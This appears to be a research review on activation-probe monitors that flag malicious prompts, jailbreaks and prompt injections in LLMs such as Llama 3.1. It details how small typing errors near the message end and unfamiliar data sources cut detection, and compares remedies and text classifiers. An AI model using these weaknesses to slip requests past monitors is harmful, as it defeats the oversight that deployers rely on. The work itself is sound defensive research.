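To test a working monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probe reads the model's activations at the end-of-message marker in layer 31, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 168,440 samples from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. The harmless samples include coding questions, emails and customer support requests, while the malicious ones include requests for harmful help, attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to divert a model from its task. They trained the probe on four fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set.

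They then added up to five small errors to each test prompt:

- a period in place of a final question mark
- a neighboring-key typo in the last word
- another such typo at least three words earlier
- a wrongly capitalized letter before a punctuation mark
- an added or missing final period

Not every error fits every prompt, and prompts have 3.3 changed characters on average. David and colleagues describe each error as ordinary but do not claim that users make this combination of errors. The combination is a demanding test for a probe that reads the end of the message, because most of the errors are near the end.

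The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that score above a monitor's alarm threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of malicious prompts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare monitors fairly, researchers fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report the true positive rate at that setting.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
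|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9980 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.9925 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

Out of 10,000 malicious prompts, the probe misses 260 when they are clean and 1,460 when they contain the errors. Allowing 5% false positives would reduce the misses on misspelled prompts to 330, but it would also raise false alarms from 10,000 to 50,000 per million harmless prompts.

The AUROC barely moves because it is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range from 0% to 1% makes up only a hundredth of this average. If detection fell by 12 points throughout that range and nowhere else, the AUROC would drop by 0.0012. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives another example, a monitor that combines activations with other signals. Its AUROC is 0.957, but it catches only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below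 5%.

David and colleagues chose a new threshold for the misspelled prompts, so that exactly 1% of the misspelled harmless ones would trigger an alarm. The 12-point loss remains even after this recalibration. A monitor that kept its old threshold would probably also raise more false alarms, since the errors raise the scores of some harmless prompts. Most scores hardly change. The median shift for malicious prompts is zero, but scores for the worst-affected 5% fall by about 0.5 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale.

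Numerical noise harms probes much less than typing errors do. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) ran identical prompts with different batch sizes and numerical precisions, which slightly changes the activations. The accuracy of probes on the prompt never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

The errors could also have changed what the prompts mean, in which case a lower score might be correct. To check this, David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 594 pairs of the three models' responses to clean and misspelled prompts. It found that the models understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs and gave equivalent responses in 76.6%. The second figure also covers a much heavier test with typos in every second word, although the blog post attributes it to this set of errors alone. For Llama's malicious prompts with the lighter set, the request was understood the same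 way in 98% of pairs, so changed meaning is unlikely to explain most of the 12 points.

It is harder to determine how much of the loss comes from failed word assembly. The errors can change how a word is split, but David and colleagues do not separate this effect from the others. Several of the errors affect only punctuation or capitals, so there is no word to repair. Testing each error separately, and sorting the misspelled words by whether their number of tokens changed, could show how much failed assembly contributes. The result also comes from a single layer of one model. The rotations in Qwen and Gemma make a similar loss plausible in those models, but the experiment did not include probes on them.

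### Reading more than one position

A probe can also read many tokens and pool them into one score. If s_j is the score at token j, the simplest method is to average:

score = (1/n) Σ_j s_j

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare this with two other methods in their work on monitors for Google's Gemini models. Attention pooling replaces 1/n with weights that the probe computes from the activations, so some tokens count more than others. MultiMax has several heads, takes each head's highest score over all tokens, and adds these up:

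score = Σ_h max_j s_hj

David and colleagues tested versions of all three on the errors near the end and on prompts with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in detection, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| End marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
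| All tokens, small network, then average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, attention pooling | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling nearly eliminates the drop in detection caused by typing errors near the end, but using a more powerful classifier does not. When David and colleagues replaced the linear probe at the end marker with a small neural network, the errors still lowered detection by 12.5 points, about as much as with the linear probe. The position of the probe therefore matters far more here than the size of the classifier.

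Averaging helps when there are only a few errors. If two of 16 vectors each move by a distance d, the average of all 16 moves by at most d/8. If half of the vectors move that far, the average can move by d/2, however long the text is. Attention pooling and MultiMax can base their output on tokens that the typos have not disturbed, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

David and colleagues attribute the 16.8-point loss to plain averaging, which cannot give damaged tokens less weight. This can't be the whole reason, because the average of the last 16 tokens is also a plain average and loses only 4.5 points. The two probes differ in how many tokens they read, whether a network transforms each token first, and how they were trained. Testing a linear average over all tokens would help separate these causes. The differences between attention pooling, MultiMax and the 16-token average are too small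 to rank them, given how much the first two vary between test sets.

Oddly, typos in half of the words harm the probe at the end marker less than three or four wrong characters do. This is probably because the set with three or four wrong characters changes the punctuation right before the marker, while the set with more typos doesn't change punctuation.

### What pooling costs

Averaging over many tokens dilutes the effect of typos, but it also dilutes the signal a monitor is looking for. In a text of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts that were mostly code. The probes that used averaging missed 99% of the harmful requests.

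MultiMax missed only 0.4% of the harmful requests, but it also flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. In a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens, at least one is likely to score high by chance. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Their test sets do not cover ordinary typos, so it is unknown how well this design withstands them.

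Switching to pooling also requires training a new probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. This worked less well than reading the last token alone. The vectors at other positions have a different average and spread, so a direction that separates the classes at one position may not separate them at another.

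Pooling can lower a probe's performance on clean text, even when the probe was trained on pooled activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that averaging over all tokens performed clearly worse than reading the last token on a version of GPT-4o. But *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probes while Qwen3 models reasoned step by step, and found that the average and the maximum both gave stable scores, while the last token did not.

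### Training on misspelled text

The second remedy keeps the probe at the end marker and adds typing errors to its training data. David and colleagues added errors near the end of each training prompt. Each of four kinds of error had a 50% chance of being applied, and every prompt received at least one. They tested the probe on the same five-part combination as before. Detection on misspelled prompts rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and detection on clean prompts stayed at about 97.5%.

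Some of the remaining loss comes from errors that were in the probe's training data. The probe detects 95.7% of malicious prompts when the only error is a typo in the last word, and 95.5% when the only error is an added or missing final period. Because the period error lowers detection about as much as the typo, these results suggest that better word assembly alone would not make the probe robust.

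Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that such training has limits. They trained probes on the last token of a statement to tell true statements from false ones, in ten models from four families. They then altered the statements, for example by adding one to five wrong characters or stray punctuation marks, and trained new probes on the altered text. These probes still separated true from false less well than probes on the original statements, and they did worse the more unusual the altered text was for the model. If this holds for malicious prompts, some of the loss occurs in the activations themselves, and retraining a probe at the same position would not recover it.

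The size of the effect depends on the model. Gemma 3 4B was almost unaffected, while Llama 3.1 70B declined the most in the main comparison. But a small decline can also mean that the probe was already close to guessing on clean text. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of a comparison of model sizes for this reason. Their measure of decline also includes heavier changes, such as translation into French and Spanish, so it does not isolate the effect of typos.

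### Reading after a fixed suffix

The third remedy relies on the fact that a typo mainly affects nearby tokens. The system adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the end of the suffix instead of the end of the message. The suffix asks the model to reflect on the message and to answer completely, accurately and clearly.

The model's reply doesn't change, because the model never uses the suffix to write it. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The system runs the model on the suffix using this cache, reads the activation, deletes the suffix's entries and starts the reply from the end of the user's message. On the hardware that David and colleagues used, this takes less than 4 extra milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for 32 requests processed together.

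The table compares the probes that read a single position, for 10,000 malicious prompts at 1% false positives.

| Probe | Missed when clean | Missed with errors near the end |
|---|---|---|
| End marker, trained on clean text | 260 | 1,460 |
| End marker, trained on misspelled text | 246 | 616 |
| End of the suffix, trained on clean text | 74 | 135 |

With the suffix, the errors lower detection by only 0.6 points, about the same as with pooling. The probe also improves on clean text, so the suffix must do more than distance the probe from typos. Part of its benefit comes from the chat format. When David and colleagues put the suffix in a separate system message, the remaining rotation was roughly half as large as when they added the same words to the user's message. They did not report how the suffix performs with typos in every second word, where errors throughout the message could still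 affect the probe through attention.

On clean text, a probe can be less accurate when it reads further from the user's words. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe for short-term versus long-term choices was 99.2% accurate at the last token of the text, but about 93% accurate at a fixed formatting token after it. That experiment had no suffix prompting the model to consider the text again, which may explain the difference.

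The wording of the suffix also affects detection. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared several versions on datasets that the probe had not trained on. A neutral request to read the message carefully lowered detection at 1% false positives by 9.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it by 4.7 points in Qwen3.5 9B and 17.3 in Gemma 4 12B. The Llama result conflicts with the earlier paper, where a neutral suffix raised detection on unfamiliar datasets by 8.4 points. The two papers used different wordings and collections of datasets.

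A suffix prompting the model to classify the message as malicious or benign did better, with gains of 19.6 points in Llama, 4.5 in Qwen and 24.2 in Gemma. David and Fomin did not repeat the typing-error tests with this suffix, so it is unclear whether it protects the probe from typos as well as the neutral one did.

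## Do probes at any layer hold up better than text classifiers?

A few typing errors lowered the detection rate of a probe at the end of the message by 12 points. David and colleagues did not test a text classifier, which might have lost more or less. A probe reads the model's activations, while a text classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt. The third monitor in the comparison, an output-level classifier, reads the reply, so it can act only once the model has started to write.

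### The arguments for and against probes

Probes in the middle layers might hold up better than text classifiers because the model has usually combined a word's fragments by then, and has often recovered the intended word despite a typo. A text classifier has to make sense of "develpoment" by itself. Some classifiers are also small. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector of prompt injections, has 86 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

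But other text classifiers, such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, are full-sized language models and presumably reassemble words in much the same way. Developers can also train every layer of such a classifier for its task, whereas a probe can only use what the monitored model computes in order to predict text.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing. Suppose that an activation contains two numbers. One of them, m, is 1 for malicious prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The other, c, describes the format: it is 2 for prompts that contain tool calls and −2 for ordinary chat. If all the malicious prompts in the training data contain tool calls and none of the harmless ones do, every training example lies at (1, 2) or (−1, −2). A standard linear probe, whose training also keeps the weights small, then gives the format twice the weight of the malice:

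score = m + 2c

A harmless prompt with a tool call scores −1 + 4 = 3 and sets off an alarm, while a malicious prompt in ordinary chat scores 1 − 4 = −3 and passes. Testing on prompts from the same sources would not reveal the problem, because m and c always have the same sign in those prompts.

### Testing on datasets the probe has not seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for this kind of error by training a linear probe on 16 of a benchmark's 17 datasets, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts. Six of its datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones.

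The probe on Llama 3.1 8B has an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts come from the same sources, but 0.912 on sources left out of training. The AUROC drops from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen 3.5 2B.

A classifier trained on activations from layer 31 of Llama correctly identified which of 18 sources a prompt came from 89% of the time. Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best identify the source and retrained the probe that detects dangerous prompts. Its accuracy on unfamiliar sources fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the directions that encode a prompt's source therefore seem to also encode whether it is dangerous. Seven attempts to correct for the source raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

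These results support the objection to probes only indirectly. The sources differ in subject, length, format and kind of attack, so a probe could fail on a new source either because it relied on formatting or because the attack was unfamiliar. Fomin also did not change the wording or spelling of individual prompts.

David and colleagues repeated the test with 29 sources and then added typing errors. They set the linear probe at the end marker to a 1% false positive rate and averaged its detection rate over the seven sources that contain both malicious and benign prompts. It detected only 38.9% of malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources, compared with 97.4% in the ordinary test. Typing errors near the end of the prompt lowered detection by another 3.5 points. The drop was smaller than the 12 points on familiar sources mainly because the probe already missed most malicious prompts. On two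 unfamiliar sources where the probe still worked well, typing errors lowered detection about as much as on familiar ones.

The fixed suffix that nearly removed the effect of typing errors on familiar data helped less on unfamiliar data. It raised detection on clean prompts to 47.2%, but typing errors still lowered detection by 4.5 points. At least on average, the suffix did not make the probe more resistant to typos there.

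APIGen-MT, one of the 29 sources, resembles the invented example. It contains only harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. When David and colleagues left it out of training, all five of their probe designs raised false alarms on more than 97% of it. The tool-call format can't fully explain this, because the training data still included other harmless examples of tool use. The researchers attribute the failure to a shift in the scale of the probes' scores on unfamiliar data.

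### Comparing layers

If probes benefit from the model's repair of damaged words, their robustness should depend on the layer. Fomin tested probes at five of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B (numbered 0 to 31) on the unfamiliar sources. The last column below, calculated from Fomin's results for the individual sources, leaves out BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code, most of which contain hidden malicious instructions.

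| Layer | Accuracy on all sources | Accuracy on BIPIA | Accuracy without BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 71.6% | 7.4% | 82.2% |
| 23 | 71.9% | 7.9% | 82.6% |
| 25 | 74.2% | 14.2% | 84.2% |
| 27 | 82.3% | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| 31 | 81.8% | 63.1% | 85.0% |

The late layers seem about ten points better, but most of that difference comes from BIPIA. Without it, the best and worst layers are less than four points apart.

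Even the BIPIA result may be weak evidence about what the layers contain. More than 95% of its prompts are malicious, so a probe that labeled every prompt harmless would have an accuracy just under 5%. The probes at layers 19 and 23 do little better. They may be unable to recognize the attacks, or nearly all their scores may simply fall below the fixed threshold of 0.5. For the layer-31 probe, the best threshold on BIPIA was 0.01. The AUROC at each layer would distinguish between the two explanations, but the sweep reports only accuracy.

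No layer is best for every source. On LLMail, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, probe accuracy is 56% at layer 23, 84% at layer 27 and 71% at layer 31. The token at which the probe reads activations can matter more than the layer. Moving the layer-31 probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply lowers accuracy on LLMail from 71% to 29%, but raises it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%.

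A partial test on Llama 3.3 70B had equally mixed results. Probes at layers 50 and 79 of 80 have almost the same overall accuracy, 83.0% and 82.5%. But on InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the output of tool calls, accuracy is 29% at layer 50 and 65% at layer 79. On BIPIA, the layer 50 probe is more accurate.

All of these layers come well after the point where Llama models assemble most words, so the comparison cannot show whether a probe works better when it reads activations after assembly than before. Finding out would require testing the first few layers as well, on both correctly spelled and misspelled prompts.

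McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did include earlier layers when choosing which layer of Llama 3.3 70B to probe. Accuracy on their training data rises until layer 30 of 80, then declines slowly. This peak is much earlier than the best layer in Fomin's sweep. McKenzie and colleagues averaged over all tokens in this test, while Fomin read a single token at the end of the message. That could explain the difference, since late layers prepare the reply at the end of a prompt but only the next word elsewhere. However, the models and tasks also differed.

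Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested 16 layers across four models, but their main question was whether a more complex probe detects harmful prompts better. They averaged the activations of all tokens into a vector z and added further terms to the linear score. With one extra term, the score is

score = b + w · z + zᵀWz

The last term multiplies pairs of entries in z, so it can respond to two features that are harmful only together. For some models and kinds of harmful prompt, classifiers of this type were up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe.

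More complex probes may not do better on unfamiliar data. In Fomin's test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.841 on unfamiliar sources, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues did not alter the spelling of the prompts, so their experiments do not show at which layer probes handle typos best.

### Truth probes and the model's own answers

Haller and colleagues come closer to testing the argument for probes. Besides training probes on altered true and false statements, they collected the models' own judgments. They did this by giving the model six solved examples, followed by a new statement and the options "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect". If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters, the score is

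P(True) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A language model that answers a question about a text is acting as a text classifier, though here it is also the model the probe reads.

To measure how unusual each altered version is, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order raise it. Haller and colleagues plotted the AUROC for each version of a dataset against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. The more negative the slope, the faster the method declines as the text becomes stranger.

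| Statements | Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | Llama 3.1 8B, own answer | Llama 3.1 70B, linear probe | Llama 3.1 70B, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

In the 8B model, the probe holds up somewhat better on True-False and TruthfulQA, and the other two sets show little difference. Given the uncertainties, all of these differences could be due to chance. In the 70B model, the model's own answer declines more slowly than the probe on all four sets, and a probe that uses a neural network declines even faster than the linear one.

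The slopes are hard to compare between models. The paper calls them standardized, but a slope standardized in the usual way, with a single predictor, cannot go below −1. If they instead measure the change in AUROC per unit of perplexity, a larger model could have steeper slopes because it predicts all the text better, so the same loss of AUROC occurs over a smaller range of perplexity. This cannot explain why the 70B model's answers hold up better than the probe on its activations, since the same perplexities apply to both.

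The comparison favors the probes in that Haller and colleagues trained new ones for every altered version, while a deployed probe would usually have seen only ordinary text. But the choice of layers may disadvantage them. The researchers tried six layers (16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last) and kept the one that worked best on unaltered statements. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they tested none between about 35% and 90% of the way through, where there could be a more robust layer.

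The readout position also differs, because the probe reads the last token of the statement while the model answers several tokens later, after being asked whether the statement is correct. Moving a probe past a short suffix can make it less sensitive to typos. Training a probe at the position where the model is about to choose A or B would show how much of the model's advantage comes from answering in words and how much from reading later.

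### Probes against text classifiers

Fomin compared the layer-31 probe with three text classifiers on unaltered prompts: Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. The probe's training data excluded the test source. Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each classifier's false positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks each detected.

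| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% false positives | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreak | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Instructions hidden in outside text | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | – | 24.3% | – | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
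| Attempt to extract a password | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

In the paper's table, Prompt Guard 2 detects 37.3% of the instructions hidden in outside text, while the probe detects 20.5%. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that probes detect more of these attacks than any of the three text classifiers at equal false positive rates.

Llama Guard 3 is far better than the probe at detecting directly harmful requests, the task Meta trained it for, and worse at everything else. Fomin trained the probe on a broad mixture of attacks but used the text classifiers as released, so this result is more informative about the training data than about whether it is better to read text or activations. A fairer test would fine-tune a text classifier on the same sources as the probe, with the same source held out.

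Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction may not show that it can recognize extraction attempts. All these prompts begin with the same system message, which gives the model a secret password and tells it not to reveal the password, and the benchmark contains no harmless prompts with that message. A classifier that flagged every prompt containing the message would also score 100% and raise no false alarms.

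The results for Llama as a judge depend heavily on its instructions. In a separate test on hidden instructions, it detected 11% of them with a simple instruction, 46% with three solved examples and 93% when told to act as a security analyst. But the analyst version also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. The probe detected 68% at about the same false positive rate as the version with examples (3.4%). The judge and the probe used the same model, so its activations evidently contain information that these instructions did not bring out in its answers. The probe also learned from tens of thousands of labeled examples, while the judge had three at most.

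McKenzie and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the task of detecting "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They used conversations written by GPT-4o to train probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and to fine-tune several smaller language models. They also prompted language models to make the judgment without training. They tested all three methods on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and harmful requests.

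The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They beat the 1B models, the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 12B, whether prompted or fine-tuned. The prompted Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B beat the probes. So did the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which learned from the same data as the probes and has about a ninth as many parameters as the probed model. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B did worse than this smaller Llama, but McKenzie and colleagues suggest that they may not have found the best training settings for Gemma.

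At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe tested detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text classifier detected 55%. Adding as few as 32 examples from the test setting to a probe's training data improved its performance, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The fine-tuned text classifiers did not get the same extra examples.

The researchers also trained probes on conversations in one language, length, tone or style and tested them on the others. They found no significant effect on accuracy, but all the conversations came from the same artificial dataset, and they didn't test typos. In handwritten examples, a single word could mislead the probe. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed "emergency".

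The text classifiers might have made the same mistake, because they learned from the same data. The first conversations GPT-4o generated relied heavily on telltale words, and McKenzie and colleagues had to filter the data to reduce this. Any classifier risks learning surface cues, whether it reads activations or text.

### What each monitor costs

The clearest advantage of probes is that they require much less computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a text classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while their attention-pooling probe needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384, about a millionth as many. This assumes that the monitored model is running anyway and that the developer can read its activations. If the developer has to run a second open model just to supply activations, the probe requires about as much computation as a text classifier of that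 size.

Google has added probes to some production deployments of Gemini, a project that Kramár and colleagues acknowledge in their paper.

A system can also use both kinds of monitor. McKenzie and colleagues ran the probe on every conversation, sent those with scores near the middle to a language model, and then averaged the two scores. When the language model was the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending it 40% of conversations was enough to match its performance when run on all of them. Adding a text classifier weaker than the probe still improved the results, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

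We don't know whether their mistakes also differ on misspelled text. But a first filter can have a much higher false positive rate than a monitor that blocks users, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest 20% to 40%. A higher rate should also help with typos, since the errors that David and colleagues tested reduced the probe's detection much less at a false positive rate of 5% than at 1%.

### Text classifiers and misspelled prompts

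None of these comparisons shows how typos would affect the text classifiers. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) review the older evidence in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* and conclude that misspellings seriously lower the performance of language software, including text classifiers. The damage depends on the task. Some early studies found that misspellings hardly affected sorting edited documents by topic, which makes sense because a long document contains many words that indicate its topic.

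Much of this evidence predates large language models. Sperduti and Moreo found that research on new remedies has slowed since these models appeared, probably because experiments on them are expensive. Tests of language models on misspelled benchmarks suggest that newer text classifiers could be more robust. But detecting attacks is a different task, and the results don't show how well these classifiers would do it at a false positive rate of 1%.

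One practical advantage of text classifiers is that a developer can run a spelling corrector on a copy of the prompt before classifying it, without changing what the main model receives. A probe reads activations that the model computed from the original text, so using the corrected copy would require running the model a second time. But Sperduti and Moreo point out that there is often no single correct form, as with "labor" and "labour", and that correcting dialect can remove useful information. A corrector might also turn an unfamiliar technical term into a common word, which could hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

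Classifiers that read a model's output avoid much of the problem, because instruction-tuned models usually answer a misspelled request in correctly spelled text. David and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and found that, with three or four typing errors per prompt, replies to malicious requests remained equivalent in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model.

Typos can also change whether the model refuses. Across three models and both light and heavy typing errors, refusal differed within 27 of 294 malicious pairs. In 12 of them the model refused only the misspelled version, and in 15 it complied only with the misspelled version, mostly when every second word contained a typo. An output-level classifier would be most useful in those 15 cases, since the harmful content appears in the reply even if the typos misled a probe. However, it can detect that content only after the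 model has begun to produce it. David and colleagues did not run one on these replies, so its detection rate is unknown.

### Comparing all three on the same prompts

None of the five studies in the table answers this question directly, because none varies the layer, the surface form and the type of monitor together.

| Study | Layers | Surface form | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Five, from 19 to 31, in the main model | Not varied separately from the source | Probes, text classifiers and a prompted judge |
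| Haller and colleagues | Six in most models, with results only for the best on clean text | Typos, punctuation, word order, negation and translation | Probes and the model's own answer |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Many, but on training data only | Language, length, tone and style, for probes only | Probes, prompted models and fine-tuned models |
| David and colleagues | One for the probes | Typos, punctuation and capitals | Probes only |
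| Oldfield and colleagues | 16 across four models | Not varied | Probes only |

Haller and colleagues had most of the necessary data. They extracted activations from several layers for both clean and altered statements, and they scored the same statements with the model's own answers. Reporting the AUROC for every layer instead of only the best one would show whether typos affect some layers less than others, at least for judging truth.

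To compare them at detecting malicious prompts, researchers could fine-tune a text classifier and train a probe at every layer on the same correctly spelled prompts, then test them all on correct and misspelled versions of prompts from a source not used in training. If probes withstand typos because the model repairs misspelled words, the drop in performance from typos should shrink over the layers where the model assembles words. Typos should also hurt the probes less than a small text classifier, but not necessarily less than one built from the same language model.
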